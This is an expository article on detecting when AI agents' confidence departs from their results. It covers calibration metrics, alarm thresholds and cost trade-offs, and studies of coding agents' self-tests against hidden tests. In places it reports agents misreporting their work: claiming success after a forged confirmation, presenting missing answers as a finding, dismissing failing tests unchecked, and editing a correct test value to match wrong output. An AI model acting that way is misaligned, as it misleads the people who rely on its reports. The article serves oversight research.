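# Detecting when an AI agent's confidence departs from its results: self-checks, verifiers and alarm thresholds

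## Confidence, outcomes and the arithmetic of alarms

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a robot arm. When it stops, it usually reports how the work went, either in words or, if asked, as a probability of success. People who delegate long tasks seldom follow every step, so they often have little other information about the result. Researchers have developed several ways to compare these reports with the actual results and to raise an alarm when the two seem to differ.

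An agent can declare a task finished when it isn't. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on self-hosted versions of seven consumer websites, altered in ways that a competent user could work around. One task was to return an item on the Amazon site. The agent, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted the return and received a forged success message, but the server's records did not change. At step 5 the agent declared the run finished without checking the order status. The same model completed the same return on the unaltered site.

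Under tampering, between 54% and 85% of the runs that the six text-reading agents declared finished had failed. Yin and colleagues designed the sites to cause trouble, so these are not everyday rates. Agents reported much more accurately in *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark in which they translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. An independent grader's verdicts matched 2,959 of 2,969 final reports, and the other ten all falsely claimed success. Much of that accuracy is probably because Lean rejects a faulty proof immediately, so an agent can find the error before it reports.

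### Terms, and two different jobs

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt (actions, tool outputs and messages). Its outcome is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and something other than the agent must judge this. For the Amazon return, a program compared the shop's final records with those the task required. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability of success, whatever its source. It is called stated confidence when the agent puts it in words. If the agent says only "done", it gives no number, and a crude but workable convention is to count its confidence as 1. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a claim of completion a false success when the state of the environment contradicts it.

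A verifier is a separate model or program that scores an agent's work or predicts its outcome. It gives an estimate that can be wrong, but usually does so sooner and with fewer resources than the judge of the outcome, whose verdict people treat as the truth.

When an agent is partway through an attempt or has just stopped, and the outcome is still unknown, detection means predicting which confident-looking attempts have failed or will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as P(Y = 1 | h), the probability that the whole attempt ends in success given its history h so far. The paper uses eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step because long tasks allow many valid routes, so "a correct step" has no clear meaning.

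Later, once the outcomes are known, for example because hidden tests have run or a customer has complained, someone can test whether confidence still matches results. This takes many attempts, because one in ten attempts with a confidence of 0.9 should fail, so a single failure doesn't show that the confidence was wrong. A signal can be good for one of these jobs and bad for the other, as the arithmetic below shows.

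Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They also asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true. P(IK) worked well on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to new kinds, where its probabilities matched the results poorly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended this work on prediction from single answers to whole tasks.

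### One hundred tasks, three divergence scores

Take an agent that attempts 100 tasks and gives one of two confidences.

| Confidence | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| All (mean 0.78) | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |

A divergence score measures how far confidence lies from the outcome, or from a verifier's estimate of it. The simplest is confidence minus outcome, c − y. An attempt with confidence 0.9 scores 0.9 if it fails and −0.1 if it succeeds. The average score over many attempts is mean confidence minus the base rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues call this average overconfidence, and here it is 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20. Positive and negative errors cancel, so an agent whose confidence is 20 points too high on hard tasks and 20 points too low on equally many easy ones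 would score zero.

The difference c − y can be computed only once the outcome y is known. Replacing y with a verifier's estimate v gives c − v, which is available immediately. If the agent's confidence is 0.9 and the verifier's estimate is 0.3, the difference is 0.6. Any error in the verifier's estimate carries over to this score. In the Amazon case, a verifier that read only the trajectory would have read the same forged message and might well have agreed with the agent, while one that reloaded the order page would have found the order unchanged. Agreement between agent and verifier is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the verifier's evidence is independent of the agent's.

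The remaining version adds up c − y over a stream of tasks, to catch a drift too small to show in any one of them. A standard form is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + (c − y) − k)

The allowance k is a small amount subtracted each time so that chance variation does not build up. With k = 0.1, each failure at 0.9 confidence adds 0.8 to the total for the agent above, and each success at 0.9 subtracts 0.2. The total climbs by 0.1 per task on average, so an alarm set at 5 would go off after about 50 tasks. A well-calibrated agent's total would drift down by 0.1 per task on average and keep returning to zero. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula within a single attempt, adding up signs of trouble from step to step.

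### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. The confidence of the agent in the example is 20 percentage points too high in both groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which here is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.20.

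Real confidences take many values, so researchers have to sort them into bands before calculating ECE. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bands with equal numbers of predictions; others use bands of equal width. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such choices can change which method scores best, so ECE figures from different papers are only loosely comparable. Small samples also raise ECE. With 100 tasks split 60 to 40, as here, an agent whose true success rates matched its confidence exactly would still show an ECE of around 0.04 or 0.05 by chance.

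The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it doesn't require grouping results into bands. Lower is better. The 42 successes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 18 failures there 0.81 each; the 16 successes at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 24 failures 0.36 each. The total is 26.2, which gives a score of 0.262 over the 100 tasks. Reporting 0.5 every time would give 0.25, slightly better than the agent's score.

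Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example contains 58 × 42 = 2,436 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has higher confidence in 1,008 pairs, the failure does in 288, and the two tie in 1,140. The AUROC is therefore (1,008 + 570) / 2,436, or about 0.65.

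Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence moves the groups to 0.7 and 0.4, which are exactly their success rates. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.222. But the order of the attempts doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.65 and failures are no easier to tell from successes. An agent that reported a confidence of 0.58 on every task would also have an ECE of zero, with an AUROC of 0.5. Lin and colleagues use such a constant predictor to show that calibration alone need not be informative.

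Murphy's (1973) decomposition of the Brier score measures calibration and discrimination separately. The score equals a term fixed by the base rate (0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.040), minus a reward for separating easy tasks from hard ones (0.022). Subtracting 0.2 from each stated confidence removed the whole penalty but left the reward at only 0.022.

The right amount to subtract has to come from a calibration set, a collection of past attempts with known outcomes used to correct a score or set a threshold. The correction holds for new tasks only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

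Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the same pattern in more extreme form. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones it believed it was at least as likely as not to settle, and give a probability for each. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts. Mean confidence was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 throughout. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, better than in the worked example. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated 0.75 or higher (23.5%), against 7.1% of the rest, although it did not solve the one problem it rated 0.90.

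The evidence that the model's confidence usefully ranks problems is weaker than the evidence that the model is overconfident. There were only nine successes, and some of them share an argument. The researchers also did not hold effort constant across problems, so the ranking may partly reflect where the model worked harder. These limitations could not easily explain the 51-point gap between confidence and success.

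### Setting a threshold

An alarm turns a score into a decision. In the 100-task example, let it go off whenever confidence is below 0.7. It flags the 40 attempts at 0.6, of which 24 failed and 16 succeeded. Three rates describe the result:

- The detection rate is the share of failed attempts that the alarm flags, here 24 of 42, or 57%. Statisticians call it power, and some papers call it recall.
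- The false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that it wrongly flags, here 16 of 58, or 28%.
- Precision is the share of flagged attempts that really failed, here 24 of 40, or 60%.

The alarm misses all 18 failures with a confidence score of 0.9, which are the ones a user would most want to hear about. Raising the threshold above 0.9 would catch them only by flagging all 100 attempts, because the 42 successes in that group have the same score. Neither a different threshold nor recalibration can separate these failures from the successes. That requires other evidence, such as a hidden test, the database, the model's internal states or a verifier's reading of the work.

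Recalibration can still change what a fixed threshold does, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out. In the example, an alarm at 0.5 flags no attempts before the subtraction and 40 after it. The shift can be large with real agents. Halfway through the long tasks in that paper, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. A threshold reused from another agent, or from an earlier version of the same one, is likely to behave differently.

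Moving the threshold trades missed failures against false alarms. Kumar and colleagues measured this trade-off on a desktop agent that fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, so they built an alarm on behaviour an outsider can observe, including token use, repeated actions and screen changes. They ran it at three settings, each with a statistical guarantee on the false alarm rate. The counts and precision below are calculated from their rates.

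| Setting | Failures flagged (of 71) | Successes flagged (of 290) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 7 | 28% | 2.4% | 74% |
| Middle | 30 | 19 | 42% | 6.6% | 61% |
| Loose | 43 | 46 | 61% | 15.9% | 48% |

At the loose setting the alarm finds twice as many failures as at the strict one, and about half of its flags are wrong.

### The effect of the base rate

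Detection and false alarm rates each describe one kind of attempt, failures or successes. Precision mixes the two, so it depends on how many of each there are. With detection rate D, false alarm rate F and base rate b,

precision = D(1 − b) / [D(1 − b) + Fb]

If the example's alarm, with the same D of 57% and F of 28%, is applied to 1,000 tasks of which 95% succeed, it catches about 29 of the 50 failures but also flags about 262 of the 950 successes. Precision falls from 60% to about 10%, so a reviewer opens about nine successful attempts for every failed one. At this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 3% for half of the flagged attempts to be failures.

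So alarms become harder to run as agents improve, even if the signal behind them is as good as before. When an agent usually fails, even a weak alarm can have high precision, which makes precision hard to interpret without the base rate. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, an alarm on every conjecture rated below 0.75 would have flagged 70 problems, of which 65 stayed unsolved, a precision of 93%. It would also have flagged five of the nine successes, a false alarm rate of 56%. Flagging all 87 problems, or a random selection of them, would have given a precision of about 90%.

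Calibration also changes on the 1,000 easier tasks, where attempts with confidence 0.6 succeed 90% of the time and those with confidence 0.9 succeed 97% of the time. The agent that was 20 points overconfident is now about 14 points underconfident, although its AUROC is still 0.65. Applying the earlier correction of −0.2 would increase the error.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

None of this settles where the threshold should go. That depends on costs. Let M be the extra cost of a failure that slips through, compared with catching it, and let F now stand for the cost of flagging an attempt that was fine. If the probability of success is p, flagging pays when (1 − p)M is greater than pF, which is to say when

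p < M / (M + F)

The threshold is 0.5 when a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and 0.8 when a miss costs $40 and a false alarm costs $10. Lin and colleagues connect thresholds of this general kind to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer.

The formula assumes that p is a real probability, so calibration matters here. With a threshold of 0.8, the corrected confidences of 0.7 and 0.4 both fall below the threshold, so all 100 attempts are checked. This costs $580 in false alarms and misses no failures. The agent's uncorrected confidence of 0.9 stays above the threshold, so using the raw values leads to 16 false alarms and 18 misses, which cost $880. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the $300 difference is due entirely to overconfidence.

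At the same prices, the old alarm would cost more than it saves on the 1,000 tasks with 95% success. The 50 misses cost $2,000 without an alarm, while using the alarm would cost about $3,480 in total, mostly for reviewing good work. The alarm would be worth using only if a miss cost more than about nine times as much as a false alarm. That could easily be true for an agent that moves money, but it probably isn't for one that drafts code that somebody will test anyway.

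Default cut-offs hide this choice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on how security analysts handle alerts, contrasts cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 with one taken from a cost model and applied to calibrated probabilities. Another common practice is to set a limit on false alarms and accept whatever detection rate results, which can be very low. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests an early-warning monitor for agents, set the limit at 10%, and in 25 of 48 test runs the monitor stayed within it but raised no alerts at all.

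The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. Kumar and colleagues tried two responses. In the first, they set the threshold for a 10% false alarm rate and stopped the agent at each alarm. This reduced output tokens by 28%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3% because some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. In the second, they used the loose setting in the table and had a stronger model correct the plan after each alarm. Of the 46 successes that had been wrongly flagged, 38 succeeded again when rerun this way, and 23 former failures also succeeded, which raised the total from 290 solved tasks to 305.

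## Asking coding agents for their odds before, during and after a task

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, which requires no training or access to the model's internal signals. Coding tasks are convenient for checking these estimates because hidden tests determine whether a change to a program works. Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects in which the average solution alters 107 lines across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

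A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Using one model for both jobs kept ability constant, so that differences between the estimates would reflect what the estimator saw and how the researchers put the question. What it saw depended on the moment:

- Before the run, it had the task description and could search the project's files and version history.
- At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, it had the record of the steps so far. The prompt asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.
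- After the run, it had the task description and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), already applied to the project's files.

Every estimator had read-only access so that it could not see test results. In ordinary use, a reviewer could also run the code or write its own tests, though those tests may repeat the misunderstanding that made the patch wrong.

The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets. After the run, the researchers asked for the estimate in two ways, once as an ordinary review and once as a bug hunt. The averages before the run and for the bug hunt come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.

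| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| At 25% | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| At 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| At 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, bug hunt | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
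| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

### High estimates that barely separate good patches from bad

After an ordinary review, the average estimate was 38 points too high for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Gemini's estimates before the run were so close to 100% that they could hardly be used to rank the tasks. Every Brier score before and after the run was worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. The best, Claude's after the bug hunt, was 0.26.

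Oddly, AUROC was slightly higher before the run than after an ordinary review for all three models, even though the later estimator could see the finished patch. The evidence for this difference is thin. GPT scored 0.62 before (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70), while Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way, but chance alone would produce that one time in four even if the results were independent, and these models worked on the same tasks. The safer reading is that seeing the patch did not help much.

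Their explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from what makes the task hard. One task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The estimator that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

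### Doubt during the run

Confidence fell partway through 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell in successful runs as well as failed ones. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout, so a falling estimate did little to show when someone should stop a run or step in.

Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points). This difference may be chance, since p was 0.04 and it was one of three such comparisons. An alarm that went off whenever Claude's confidence fell would have flagged 97 of the 100 runs, including at least 24 of the 27 successes. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, but that figure is very uncertain because only 22 runs succeeded.

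Claude's ECE halfway through was 0.19, better than after either kind of review. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because its estimates were falling from 58% to 17% and passed the true success rate of 27% between the second and third checkpoints. Any estimate that falls steadily, whatever happens in the run, will look fairly well calibrated around the time it passes the success rate.

Three quarters of the way through the run, Claude was 10 points underconfident, the only case of underconfidence in the table. The estimator that then saw the finished patch gave 61% on average, 44 points higher. Since most of the patches were wrong, the last quarter of the run is unlikely to have justified such a large rise. The estimate probably rose because a finished job looks more promising than an unfinished one.

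A live monitor would also have trouble using these checkpoints, because nobody knows when a run is 75% complete until it has ended.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The ordinary post-run prompt asks for the probability that the patch is correct. The adversarial prompt, the bug hunt in the table, instructs the reviewer to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability.

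The difference mattered in a task on OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent had to make a new identifier available in search results, so it added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched the way other identifiers worked and put the chance of success at 85%. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that the function preparing the output would omit the new field even if the search returned it. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch failed.

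Across all tasks, the adversarial prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. If most patches fail and most estimates are high, a prompt that makes the reviewer lower all its estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no faults in the patches.

To separate the two effects, the researchers subtracted each patch's adversarial estimate from its ordinary estimate, then averaged the drop separately for patches that passed and patches that failed.

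| | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, and AUROC did not improve. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad patches, as expected if the reviewer was finding real bugs, and AUROC rose. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a larger sample is needed to determine whether the prompt adds information for these two models.

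A fixed threshold catches more failures with the bug hunt than with the ordinary review. In the ordinary review, 72% of failed patches received an estimate of 0.7 or more, compared with 45% in the bug hunt. An alarm on estimates below 0.7 would therefore have caught 28% of failures with the ordinary review and 55% with the bug hunt. Kaddour and colleagues don't give the matching figures for successful patches, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The bug hunt costs 52 cents per patch in computing, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

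### Rescaling confidence on known outcomes

If a prompt only lowers every estimate, arithmetic can do the same job for almost nothing. Platt scaling uses a calibration set to fit an S-shaped curve that turns stated confidence into a success rate. In a common version, with c as the stated confidence,

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)), where x = ln(c / (1 − c))

Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a widens or narrows the gaps between them. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.2, for example, a stated 90% becomes 47% and a stated 50% becomes 23%. If stated confidence has nothing to do with the outcomes, the fitted value of a is close to zero and every estimate becomes roughly the overall success rate.

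Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews and got an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug hunt. They do not say whether they tested the fitted curve on tasks they had not used to fit it. The 0.01 suggests that they did not, because on 100 fresh tasks, chance alone would typically put the success rate about four points away from even a perfect forecast. Still, an ECE several times larger than 0.01 would be much better than 0.30.

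Rescaling doesn't change the order of the patches, so GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58 and its corrected estimates must mostly be near 35%. At the costs used earlier, $40 for a miss and $10 for a false alarm, any patch with an estimate below 80% is worth checking. Nearly every patch would therefore go to a reviewer, which is the right decision when two thirds of them fail. But if the reviewer has time for only ten patches, the corrected estimates are little help in choosing which ones to check.

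It therefore makes sense to choose the question that ranks patches best and to correct the level afterwards. For GPT the best ranking came from taking the higher of the estimates before and after the run. Its AUROC was 0.68, and it was also GPT's most overconfident score, by 44 points. (It was the best of six scores on 100 tasks, so some of that 0.68 is probably luck.)

Using a single calibration curve for all patches may be too crude. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) examined 14 models on program repair, vulnerability repair and code refinement, where correctness often depends on a few local edits. Finer-grained confidence scores had lower calibration error than one score for the whole output, and fitting the curve locally instead of globally increased the advantage.

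### Deciding whether to take the job

An estimate made before a task can also be used to decide whether to attempt it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each task in one attempt, warning them that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake, and had them solve the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

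The researchers then offered the models paid work. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one, and the model could decline. It saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier decisions and results still in view. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve, so the expected profit per contract was

0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

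A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, while one that accepts only the solvable tasks earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others would earn 20 cents.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more selective, as if it had raised a threshold, without getting better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and stayed too high.

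Barkan and colleagues found that a threshold on stated confidence predicted nearly all of the models' decisions, and they take this as a sign that the stated numbers are meaningful. The models gave the number and then the decision in the same reply, so some of the agreement may come from the models matching the decision to the number they had just given. The tasks were also unusually easy to tell apart, because the researchers used only those that all the original models had solved or all had failed, leaving out the 676 with mixed results.

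### Two studies that disagree about confidence during a run

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software repairs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after every one. The researchers told each agent that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. All ten were overconfident anyway, and the models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

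Here the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study became less confident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, substantially reduced its overconfidence. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed a partial record to a separate copy and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. The models and benchmarks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain.

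The studies agree more on whether changes in confidence are informative. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps, as confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting point as confidence caught up on tasks they would fail. Opus 4.5's AUROC also declined during the run, from 0.62 to 0.52. If that pattern is real, the best time to question a Claude agent is early, before it becomes confident in a bad solution.

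Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked, but GPT-5.2-Codex stayed at about 0.53. Even so, only four of the ten models in the larger experiment ranked their tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model that reviews its own patch might be lenient because the patch looks like something it would write. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches as well as their own, on a sample of 25. Claude did not take part as a judge. The average estimates were:

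| | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as judge | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. GPT did solve more tasks in the full study. Averaged across the two judges, the preference for their own work was only two points. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so using a reviewer from another company would not have fixed this.

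Newer models can still misjudge their own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) tested six models this way in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra mistook this error for a result and presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

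### Newer models and other kinds of work

All the models in the two main studies have since been superseded, and no one seems to have repeated the studies on newer coding agents. The closest study is *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which questioned eight models before, during and after tasks that an agent carries out in a physical or simulated space. The models first forecast almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked. Their judgements were more accurate at the end than at the start, but their confidence also rose, which left ECEs between 9% and 35%, and all eight were generally overconfident.

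In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed finished data analyses and estimated how often a rerun with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70 out of 100, so an alarm set at 80 or 20 would rarely go off. They correlated only weakly with what other runs had found, at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was none.

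The old overconfidence figures almost certainly don't apply to newer coding agents, because success rates have risen so much. Claude Fable 5 solves 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. An agent that solved 80% of its tasks and gave Gemini's average estimate of 77% would be slightly underconfident, and a Platt curve fitted to GPT-5.2-Codex would wrongly lower its estimates to around 35%.

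The gap between confidence and results can return on harder tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code over many steps. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 56.8% of the individual steps but completes 18.5% of the attempts. An agent that used its pass rate on individual steps to estimate its chance of completing the whole task would be overconfident by about 38 percentage points.

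## Coding agents' own tests and work reports, checked against hidden tests and logs

A coding agent leaves evidence about its work even if nobody asks it for the probability that it succeeded. It usually writes and runs tests before it stops, and it ends with a report of what it did. Both are already in the trajectory, so either could serve as an alarm with little extra computation if it predicted whether the agent succeeded.

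### What a passing test is worth

In *FeatureARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the tests agents wrote with hidden tests. They divided 73 features from the histories of open-source projects into 263 stages, with two to ten stages per feature. The agent received the specification for one stage at a time and built on its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour after each stage, but the agent never saw the results, and any errors stayed in the code. Ten agents attempted every stage.

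The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of these 2,630 attempts. Of the attempts whose last run passed, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all attempts. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Agent's last test run | Attempts | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,941 | 1,023 | 918 | 52.7% |
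| Failed | 367 | 166 | 201 | 45.2% |
| None, or no clear result | 322 | 137 | 185 | 43% |
| All | 2,630 | 1,326 | 1,304 | 50.4% |

The agent's tests passed in 77% of the successful attempts (1,023 of 1,326) and 70% of the failed ones (918 of 1,304), so a pass is only about 1.1 times as likely on a success as on a failure. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of success by this ratio. The odds rise from 1.02 (0.504 / 0.496) to 1.11, which raises the probability of success from 50.4% to 52.7%. To raise it to 90%, a pass would have to be almost nine times as likely on a success as on a failure.

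Raising an alarm whenever an attempt's last test run did not pass would catch 30% of the failed attempts and wrongly flag 23% of the successful ones. If a passing test counts as 100% confidence, the agents were overconfident by 47 percentage points on attempts where their tests passed.

Mixing easy and hard stages might have hidden a difference in these totals, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents that had attempted the same stage. The difference was still small, with a success rate of 52.9% for agents whose tests passed and 47.9% for those whose tests failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the two rates were almost the same (68.6% and 68.1%).

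Only 24.5% of passing tests were correct after a failed stage, compared with 71.3% after a successful one. This difference is almost entirely a base rate effect, although Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' tests are least reliable after a failure. Without looking at the tests, one would expect success rates of 22.6% and 70.2%, so a pass multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.11 after a failed stage and 1.05 after a successful one. Whether the previous stage worked is much more informative than a pass, but the agent seldom knows it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

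Agents also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 attempts that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. Running the same test on the starting code would show whether the failure was already there, but agents did this before saying so in only 23 of the 321 attempts. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45% of the 367 attempts passed the hidden tests.

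### How far to trust the hidden tests

These comparisons depend on the hidden tests being fair. Wang and colleagues checked this on 60 attempts in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests, but its code still failed the hidden tests. In all 60, the agent could have found out what the hidden tests required. A specification stated the disputed behaviour explicitly in 34 cases, the specifications implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in 14.

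Hidden tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces one such error in Django, a web framework. The task was to make an explicit "flush" command send waiting output immediately. A small model instead added a flush to every write and left the explicit command ineffective. The patch passed because the official test only checked whether any flush had happened.

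### Why an agent's tests pass on broken code

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agent software on three benchmarks and found that many failures came at the end, when the agent took its own check as proof that the task was done. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined the weaknesses of such checks in agents that wrote finite-element programs, which calculate how structures deform under load. Three AI judges labelled the weaknesses in the agents' checks for all 249 finished submissions that gave wrong results, and a fourth model settled the 145 cases on which the judges disagreed. A submission could have several weaknesses.

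| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left out | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube. It failed on a distorted shape. |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its formulas were right. |
| Expected results share the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in the code and the tests. |
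| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong result. |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave impossible values. |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

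Errors shared by an agent's code and its tests are the hardest to remove by testing more. If an agent misreads the specification and bases its tests' expected results on the same misreading, the tests will pass no matter how many it writes. A similar problem occurs in FeatureARC with names and types. In 228 attempts, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, most often because a function was missing or had the wrong types. An agent's own tests would not reveal this because they use whatever names and types the agent chose.

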